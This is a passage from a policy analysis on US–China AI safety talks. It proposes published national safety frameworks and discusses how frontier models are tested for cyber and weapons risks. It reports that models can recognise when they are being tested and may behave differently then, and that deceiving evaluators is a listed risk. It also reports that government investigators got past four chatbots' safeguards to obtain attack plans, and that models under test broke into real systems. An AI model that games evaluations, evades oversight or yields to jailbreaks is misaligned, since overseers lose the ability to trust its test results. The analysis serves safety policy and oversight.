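Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects each government to make its safety decisions at home, based on its own national and political interests, whatever the other does. He therefore opposes bargaining. He thinks a government that tests models only as a concession, for instance to get better chips, will do it half-heartedly, and that half-hearted work can't solve a problem that keeps changing.

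Sheehan thinks engagement can improve each side's methods and show each side what the other is doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders in both countries will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win. He would share a technique that made a rival's models 25 percent safer even if it also made them 2 percent more capable.

Sheehan asks for exchanges of information, with binding agreements as "a bonus". He does not propose a joint promise to publish, but his reasoning supports one. A public framework supplies some of the information he says is missing, and people can read it without trusting its author. It might still describe tests that nobody runs. Sheehan thinks officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, so both governments have good reason to discuss the frameworks after publishing them.

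A commitment to publish would require a bigger change from Washington than from Beijing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House wrote a framework for overseeing the most powerful models, sent a draft to selected companies and took their edits. It then presented the final version at a meeting in early August, where it did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. In September it still planned to keep the text private. A promise to publish would force the administration to release that document or write another. China already publishes its framework, so it would mainly lose the freedom to skip a year.

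### Common guidelines and red lines

Chan wants the two countries to agree on content. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan, May 2026), a written interview, he proposes common nonbinding guidelines for deploying frontier models. The guidelines would cover help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, define high-risk uses in the same way for both countries, and set baseline restrictions on dangerous behaviour by models. He wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions.

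There is some evidence that the gap exists. A risk evaluation cited in MacCarthy and Schonander's May article found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do. But a nonbinding guideline would close the gap only if the developers with the weakest safeguards followed it, and they are presumably the least willing to. If arbitrage is the main worry, that is an argument for mandatory minimum safeguards. Chan does not go that far, and he thinks neither side is likely to accept binding limits on military AI.

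Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the dialogue could produce a crisis-management mechanism. He says the governments would use it to define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, argue that this is too much for the next phase. After the September summit, Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents.

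Several of Triolo's red lines don't belong in a national framework because they concern what governments do to each other, often in secret. His point about incident reporting does belong there, because a country without a domestic reporting system would have little to pass on.

### Binding limits

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an agreement should not be Trump's goal for now. He expects China to refuse any meaningful constraint while it believes it can catch up, and thinks nobody could verify its compliance if it accepted one. MacCarthy and Schonander use his phrases but present him as wanting the dialogue to aim for constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

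He would first widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 through much stricter export controls. He argues that China, having fallen far behind and fearing American AI, would then see a benefit in talks that placed even modest limits on the United States. He also argues that fear of detection and reprisal would make China more likely to comply with any resulting agreement.

Kimmel's account of Chinese behaviour casts doubt on this. He writes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and he considers this the stronger parallel to AI. McGuire himself writes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. If they do, a wider gap could make Beijing more suspicious of limits. McGuire gives no example of China responding as he predicts.

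*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, opposes binding limits at any stage. It describes two ways countries have defaulted on arms treaties. Japan openly left the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around its tonnage limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a huge weapons programme. The essay argues that limits on AI would be prone to both kinds of default, because inspectors can count battleships but have no comparable measure of what a model can do.

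The possibility of secret violations is a much weaker objection to a promise to publish than to a cap on capabilities, because everyone can see whether a government has issued a document by the agreed date. A country could still publish rules and secretly ignore them.

At the far end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The draft includes verification because Scher and colleagues assume that the parties won't trust each other. Trump ruled out anything close to this on the last day of the September summit, when he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported.

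The views of people who have negotiated with China are not much more encouraging about smaller steps. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks and six people from unofficial dialogues on AI safety to rate 12 topics on feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. With 13 respondents, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, the poll is only suggestive. The respondents also rated topics for discussion, not whether a pledge would work better than a treaty.

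### The 2014 climate announcement

The best precedent for parallel pledges is the climate announcement that Presidents Obama and Xi made in Beijing in November 2014, which set out two national targets in one joint text. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and aimed to get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The English text used "intends to" for both countries, and the Chinese text used 计划, "plans to".

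Neither country's climate target depended on the other's. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement and stop implementing its target. China kept its own, and in 2020 Xi moved the target date for peak emissions from "around 2030" to "before 2030". China had domestic reasons to do so, including polluted air and an interest in selling clean energy technology, so its persistence is weak evidence that the joint announcement had force. But because the targets were independent, the American withdrawal gave China no formal excuse to abandon its own.

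The analogy with climate commitments is limited because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions and compare them with a target, but the quality of a safety framework is a matter of judgement. Drafters therefore have to give outsiders something else to check.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking. The promise, which Kimmel quotes, applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not cover ordinary espionage.

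To prove a breach, the United States had to show who had broken in, that the Chinese government had ordered or knowingly supported the break-in, and why. Proving the motive was close to impossible. If hackers took the design of a jet engine, China could say its air force wanted it, even if a state-owned manufacturer later built a similar engine. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, and says neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

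However, the US security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by groups it linked to China had dropped sharply. The cause is disputed because FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese military officers in May 2014. People who credit the pledge can reply that Washington was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi agreed to it. Sceptics suspect that the hackers just became harder to detect. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

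The timing suggests that the pledge was not the main cause, though it may have helped while the threat of sanctions was fresh. The lesson for a framework commitment is to avoid "intent" and other terms that require one government to prove the other's motives, such as "good faith", "genuine" or "for safety purposes".

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Sandia National Laboratories paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call this affirmation the most significant advance to come out of the two countries' talks.

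MacCarthy and Schonander see it as parallel action, in which the two sides negotiated only when and where to say what each already wanted to say. The two authors think later understandings on AI could follow the same model, so in practice they would accept a joint announcement as long as it didn't result from a trade.

McGuire agrees that the statement was sensible but doubts that it is a model for harder commitments. He says nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one" because he can think of no other military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. This counts against red lines on military AI, but less against publishing a framework, which takes no capability away from either side.

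The statement is a single sentence, yet people describe it differently. Camp and Bachman write that the presidents agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says they agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control includes the sensors and software that warn of an attack, so a country that used AI to analyse radar data would violate the newspaper's version but comply with the actual text. Drafters should expect officials and journalists to remember a commitment as broader than it is, and keep the exact words where anyone can find them.

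The statement also named no office to follow up and set no next date, so nobody had missed an obligation. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal" and that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem very interested. In May 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still recommending that Trump reaffirm the statement and send the subject to working-level experts. RealClearWire (2026) published a call to put the promise in writing and verify it with the rigour once applied to counting warheads.

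The November 2026 understanding on military AI is weaker still. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the meeting, so its only public wording is the three versions Treasury Secretary Bessent gave on television.

### A draft text

These precedents favour pledges about something outsiders can see, which each government would want to keep even if the other failed to keep its own. Common content should be limited to questions that both frameworks must answer, because negotiating the answers could take years. The following text is an illustration that neither government has proposed.

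> By 30 September 2027, the United States, through the Department of Commerce, and China, through the Cyberspace Administration, will each publish a national AI safety framework in English and Chinese. Each framework will set out (1) which AI models developers must or should test before release, for what dangers, and who reviews the results; (2) which AI incidents developers must or should report, how quickly, and to which office; and (3) what developers and operators must or should disclose about high-risk uses, and to whom. Each framework will mark which provisions are legally binding. Each government will publish a revised edition by 30 September 2028 and every twelve months after that. Failure by one government does not release the other from this commitment.

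The commitment should name the US Commerce Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China as issuers so that responsibility for a missed deadline is clear, though other agencies might contest the choice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several US bodies competing over model evaluation, and says China still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. Commerce is the natural American issuer because it houses CAISI, and the Cyberspace Administration already guides TC260's work.

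The September date fits TC260's annual schedule and would give the United States about nine months from a Miami announcement. The phrase "must or should" lets both countries use guidance, and the sentence on binding provisions stops either from presenting guidance as law.

The last sentence will probably be the hardest to negotiate. It copies the structure of the climate targets and prevents one late document from ending the whole arrangement. An American critic could reasonably object that it gives away leverage, but a government that refuses to publish its own safety rules mostly harms its own people, so refusing provides little leverage.

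The wording deliberately leaves one gap, which is that a government could keep its promise by listing two obsolete models in answer to the first item. Closing the gap would require an agreed definition of a frontier model, which would turn the pledge into a negotiation over common content. Even with the gap, the other government and the public would see the list and could draw their own conclusions.

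### What a change of one word does

Suppose it is 1 October 2027 and the Commerce Department has published nothing. Under the draft, the United States is clearly in breach, because the text uses "will publish" and gives a date. If the text used "intends to publish" instead, the department could answer that it still intended to. China could call the delay disappointing but would have trouble calling it a broken promise. The climate targets used "intends to", and negotiators often prefer it because it makes clear that the text creates no legal obligation. A drafter who has to accept "intends to" can partly make up for the weaker wording by adding that a government that misses the date will publish its reasons.

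A commitment that says "will" is still weak if the verb after it is vague. After the October 2025 summit in South Korea, Trump said that China "will work diligently" to stop the flow of fentanyl. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) asked what that meant, and noted that several informal deals had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. Nobody can show that an official was not diligent. "Publish" is a better verb because it describes an act with a visible result.

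The second change looks more technical but would do more damage. It replaces "AI models" in item 1 with "high-risk applications". A company might build a general-purpose model that is very good at breaking into computer networks and sell access to it as a programming assistant. The original wording requires a framework to specify whether developers should test such models, and for what. Under the new wording, a framework could list medical diagnosis, power grids and recruitment, omit the programming assistant, and still comply in full. Testing would also tend to shift from the company that trained the model to the hospital or utility that bought it, which is unlikely to know how to test for hacking skills. The commitment would then no longer cover the models that led both governments to negotiate in 2026.

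Other small edits would have large effects too.

| In the draft | Changed to | Effect on a later claim of breach |
|---|---|---|
| "publish" | "develop" | A government could finish its framework and keep it secret |
| "by 30 September 2027" | "as soon as practicable" | No delay would clearly count as a breach |
| "must or should" | "must" | Guidance would no longer count, and neither country could comply without new binding rules |
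| "a revised edition" | "a review" | A government could reread the old text and change nothing |
| "does not release the other" | "on a reciprocal basis" | Either side could stop once it judged that the other had failed |

Translation can make the same changes unintentionally. Kimmel warns that an agreement carries little weight if the countries define its terms differently, and gives the example of "secure and controllable" AI, a phrase Xi used in July. It can mean protecting users or protecting a domestic industry from foreign threats. The two governments should therefore agree on the English and Chinese texts together, word by word, and each should publish both. If each released only its own version, as they did in September, a government accused of missing its deadline could point to the softer verb in its own language.

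## Testing models before release

Under the first item of the draft commitment, each framework would state which models developers must or should test, for what dangers, and who reviews the results. A working clause would also need to specify when testing happens, what result counts as a failure, what happens after a failure, and what is made public. American and Chinese practice already implies answers to most of these questions, but the two countries' answers seldom match.

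### Which models to cover

A government can choose which models to test by how much computing power was used to train them, what they can do, or how many people use them.

Computing power is the easiest of these to apply, because a developer knows the figure before training ends, but it is a crude guide to danger. As Sheehan notes, Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than their American rivals, who face no export controls. A threshold high enough to spare small American companies could therefore miss a Chinese model with the same hacking capabilities as the American models it covers.

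Under the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on their capability, using a classified benchmark of cyber skills. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. However, the threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The White House's unpublished framework under the order covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it does not clearly define either phrase and leaves out open models.

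China looks at users, since its security assessment covers only services offered to the public.

A joint clause can't rely on a secret threshold, because neither Beijing nor the public could tell whether Washington had left a model out. Excluding open models would do even more damage, because if China copied that exclusion, it would exempt DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, three of the Chinese models that worry American and British testers most. A better rule would combine a published computing threshold with a published list of ordinary benchmarks. Any model that scored as well on those benchmarks as a model already subject to testing would also need testing, however cheaply its developer had trained it. The governments could still keep the dangerous-capability tests secret.

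### Which dangers to test for

The benchmark under the June order measures only cyber skills, but other federal bodies cover some other areas. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons, in a Top Secret setting. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

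Chinese testing is mostly about what a chatbot may say. The national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The official text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), has chapters on training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The website Tech Jack Solutions lists the marks that a service has to reach:

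- Generated content: at least 90 percent of the answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The question bank covers 31 categories of risk.
- Refusals: the model must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions, which testers draw from a bank of at least 500 that it should not answer.
- Training data: more than 98 percent of a 10 percent sample must pass an automated check, and reviewers also read 4,000 items by hand.

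These figures come from a secondary source, so a drafter should check them against the standard before putting them in a negotiating text.

In the Chinese system, "safety" includes politics. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has translated a related draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translators note that its definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rule. CAISI has tested for nearly the opposite. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, included a "CCP alignment score". An answer that follows the party line on Taiwan would help a model pass in Beijing but would presumably count against it in Washington.

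A model could therefore pass one country's tests and fail the other's. Suppose a model refuses every sensitive question about Chinese politics but writes a working attack on a bank's software for anyone who calls it a security exercise. It could do well on China's question banks and still score high enough on the NSA's benchmark to need a government review. A model that hacks poorly but answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would get the opposite result.

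Some Chinese researchers test for the dangers that worry American officials. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. The laboratory then tested models for risks including deception, manipulation, self-replication, and help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It reported that no model had crossed a red line. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his own company's findings. Concordia AI also runs a public platform that compares such risks across Chinese and foreign models.

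The 2025 results predate the models that alarmed both governments in 2026, and no published Chinese rule requires companies to pass such tests before launch. But the results show that Chinese testers could assess models against a list of frontier dangers without starting from scratch. The joint text should name those dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and behaviour that evades human control. Each country could keep testing for other things, including political content, under its own rules.

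### Who tests

In China, providers test their own services. The 2024 predecessor of the national standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, was written for providers "carrying out safety assessments". Regulators then run their own system of mandatory registration and testing, which Sheehan considers flexible and constantly evolving. CSET's translators say in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that it is unclear how enforceable the new standard's stricter measures are, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers.

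Two sets of scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro show why self-testing needs a check. According to DeepSeek's data, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two with questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek's model did badly. DeepSeek had no such constraint and may have reported only the tests on which its model did well.

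CAISI can run its own tests rather than rely on a company's scores, but it needs the company's cooperation. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or disabled safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

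All this depends on a very small organisation. The Commerce Department recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work uses the older name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics or the technology industry influence its findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

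The White House Accord adds outside auditors, whom each company chooses. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors could start work a month before there are any minimum standards.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who include former NSA and NIST officials, compare company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral sources fund the writing of definitions of "safe" and "tested". This division is sensible, but it leaves open who the neutral funders would be.

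The simplest joint clause would have developers run the full set of tests and a named public body repeat a sample of them with questions the developers have not seen. The United States could name CAISI as that body. China would have to choose one, because no Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and prompting that choice would be one of the commitment's more useful effects.

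### At what stage

Under the June order, a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Axios reported that officials have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version gives more accurate results because it is the version customers will use. But by then the company's staff may have been using the model for months.

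A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In 2026, models that companies were still testing broke into real outside systems. Neither China's assessment before public launch nor an American review that starts 30 days before release addresses this problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want agreements with developers to guarantee access to internal models, and to tie that access to multiyear funding so that companies can't quietly withdraw the access or the funding.

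A clause could require companies to run a short round of tests before letting a model act on their internal networks with little supervision, and a full round before release. Companies will object that they produce new internal versions all the time. Limiting the short round to models that clearly outperform their predecessors would answer most of that objection.

Open-weight models need their own testing deadline. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, between those dates. This was the last point at which a bad result could have led Moonshot to keep the weights private. Moonshot later released them, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. The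 evaluators had only a few days and ran a limited selection of tests. A clause should treat the publication of weights as a separate release and require testing to finish before it.

### What counts as a failure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a test called The Last Ones that shows how little a few attempts can prove. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, which an attacker takes over by completing 32 steps. This would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or has processed 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

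The newer version looks twice as good, but the numbers are too small to establish that. If each attempt is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, the standard exact method gives these 95 percent intervals:

| Result | Success rate observed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 (30%) | about 7% to 65% |
| Newer version, May | 6 of 10 (60%) | about 26% to 88% |

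The intervals overlap between 26 and 65 percent. If both versions had the same true success rate, near 50 percent, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent.

If a framework set the threshold at 5 successes in 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 50 percent would score 4 or fewer, and so pass, 38 percent of the time. A developer that failed could rerun the test on the same model, and would have a 76 percent chance of at least one pass in three runs. The clause therefore has to count every run of the test. It should also forbid a retest unless the developer has changed something and says what it changed.

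A model can fail every attempt in a test and still have a true success rate above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 percent and 60 attempts, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, so 60 straight failures are just about compatible with a model that succeeds one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, after *n* failures and no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so testers need some 300 failures to show that it is below 1 percent. An attacker with a 5 percent chance per attempt needs only 14 attempts for better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

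Testers learn much more from a single success than from a single failure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access. For severe dangers, a framework should treat one complete success as proof of the capability. To claim that a model lacks the capability, a developer should have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate falls below a stated figure.

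Testers can also learn more from each attempt by recording how far the model got. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Partial progress gives an earlier warning than a count of finished attacks, which stays at zero until a model completes one.

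China's samples of 300 and 1,000 questions are large enough to avoid most of this uncertainty, but its pass marks are based on averages, which suit common, minor harms and not the rare, severe frontier dangers in a joint clause. A model can answer 15 of the 300 questions that it should refuse and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers contain insults or gambling tips, but not if one of them is a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

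Any fixed threshold will also go out of date. Four publicly released closed models had already completed The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did, so UK AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra completed in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). A framework that named particular tests could be obsolete before its first revision. A safer framework would name the capability, such as attacking a company network from start to finish without help, and let the testing body choose the current test.

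### What follows from a failure

A model can fail a test by showing a dangerous ability, or by having safeguards that don't stop people from using that ability. Developers can often repair weak safeguards and try again, but a dangerous ability is hard to remove, so the practical response is to limit who gets access to the model. With open weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards, so the decision to release has to depend on the model's abilities alone.

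In the United States, test results have no automatic consequences. The June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The government can help choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to a model and can repair their systems before it becomes widely available. This early access is useful, but it requires the AI company's agreement. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement in which companies would at first submit models voluntarily but would later have to go through the process before releasing them in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues think the plan's institutional form is reasonable.

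A Chinese provider that falls short of the standard may be unable to complete the filing it needs before launch. The consequence of falling short is therefore stronger in China than in the United States, but it applies mostly to content.

The two governments could agree that each framework will specify who must be told about a failed test, within how many days, and who decides what happens next, even if they probably couldn't agree on a common penalty. An American framework might require the company to tell CAISI within three days and then let the company make its own decision. Readers would at least know that no official had the power to stop the release.

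### How tests mislead

Even a well-designed threshold needs a test that measures the right thing, and the most common error is to underestimate the model. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full abilities "elicitation". Results depend heavily on the instructions, software tools and computing time that testers provide. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons. CAISI based its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw. A test report should therefore state the tools, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were on.

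Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The Last Ones has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers built in. A model that completes it might fail against a well-run bank.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model might therefore behave more cautiously in a test than it does with customers, and newer models may well be better at spotting the difference. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or hide tests among ordinary work, but they cannot reliably confirm that a model mistook a test for real use. TC260's framework lists the deception of evaluators as a risk, so experts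 in both countries already recognise the problem.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that test even if it made a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

A model may also change after it passes. Singer compares pre-release testing to crash-testing cars, but notes that AI models differ from cars because developers keep updating them and users keep discovering new abilities in them. Users also find ways around safeguards. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as attackers and asked four popular American chatbots for help. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended an account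 at some point, but the investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained attack plans that experts judged workable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

Nguyen and colleagues favor certifying a company's testing process and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon becomes outdated. In a framework, this would mean retesting after a major update, after someone publishes a serious way around the safeguards, and at fixed intervals in between.

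Retesting achieves much less for open-weight models. If testers discover in October that a model released in July can help make a pathogen, they can warn people, but they can't withdraw the copies. People disagree strongly about whether governments should restrict such releases, but under any policy, testing before the weights are released matters more than testing afterwards. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards and add better tools.

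### What to publish

Neither country now publishes enough for outsiders to judge its testing. The White House kept its testing framework private. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its evaluation reports. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July, but the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. China publishes its standard, including the assessment methods, but the standard doesn't show how a particular model scored.

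GAO's report is a good example of partial disclosure. It describes the scenarios, the outcome and the time the plans took, but withholds the prompts, the recipes and which chatbot produced which plan. For a government that tests many models, Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the government to set these levels before it has its first sensitive result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

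The testing section of a national framework might read as follows. Neither government has proposed this wording.

> Developers should test whether each covered model, open or closed, can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether it behaves in ways that evade human control. They should do so before giving the model broad autonomy on internal networks, before offering it to outsiders, and before publishing its weights. [Agency] will repeat a sample of the tests using questions the developer has not seen. Reports will include the number of attempts, the result's uncertainty, and the tools and computing budget used. A developer whose model crosses a published threshold should tell [Agency] within three days, and [Agency] will state what happens next. [Agency] will publish a summary within 60 days of release, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

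China could replace "should" with "must" wherever its binding rules allow. The American version would have to keep "should" unless Congress passed a law.

### What the two governments can share

Singer argues that testing for extreme risks is the right place for the two governments to start. Both worry about misuse that neither can contain alone, and each has something to learn because the tests in both countries are new, technically difficult and largely unstandardised. Talks about methods also don't require Washington to trade chips for safety promises, a deal he thinks it should reject. He proposes that the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

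But he says neither side should explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data, or share the specialised biological knowledge that some tests require. He wants the US government to consult developers closely so that officials don't unknowingly give away secrets. Sheehan sees a similar risk, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He suggests discussing only broad approaches if detailed exchanges look too dangerous.

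A workable division would be:

| Share | Keep back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of risk and definitions of capabilities | The exact classified thresholds | A developer could tune a model to stay just below the line |
| How to organise red teams and report uncertainty | Test questions and answer keys | Models that have trained on the questions will score well without having the ability |
| How much computing time and which kinds of tools testers allow | Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | Attackers could use them at once |
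| Whether a model crossed a threshold | Working exploits, recipes and pathogen designs | The result is itself dangerous |

Some of the material in the left-hand column is already public, such as NIST's guidance on the statistics of evaluations. The two governments could start by each scoring the same set of harmless transcripts and comparing the results. This would show whether they mean the same thing by "success" without revealing any dangerous questions.

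It is harder to decide which danger the two governments should discuss first. Cyberattacks prompted the talks but are a poor subject for a detailed exchange. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so its tests may reveal what it can do. Asia Society points out that Chinese operations against US infrastructure make the subject especially sensitive. It thinks biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread to third parties. There is some precedent for sharing methods in that field, but only among companies. US nuclear specialists and Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are receiving its methodology through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

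Singer's case is therefore stronger for weapons of mass destruction than for hacking. On cyberattacks, the governments could disclose only definitions, statistical methods and the fact that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Sharing that fact would be useful, since a model that can break into company networks in one country can do so in the other.

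## Responding to incidents and warning the other country

Some dangers will get past any test, and in 2026 several caused harm during the tests themselves. Under the second item of the draft commitment, each framework would specify which AI incidents developers must or should report, how quickly, and to which office. Those rules make up a national incident plan for a country's own companies and agencies to follow when something goes wrong. The incident channel that the two leaders agreed on in September connects the two governments, and a country can have either the plan or the channel without the other.

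Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks domestic reporting rules should come first. Companies run the models and hold the logs, so an official with a direct line to Beijing knows only what somebody has told the US government. Triolo told VOA that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start building the channel anyway, because that takes time and mature reporting systems may arrive too late. The two views are compatible if the channel starts as a contact point where either side can ask questions. The duty to notify could follow once companies have to report incidents.

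### What counts as an incident

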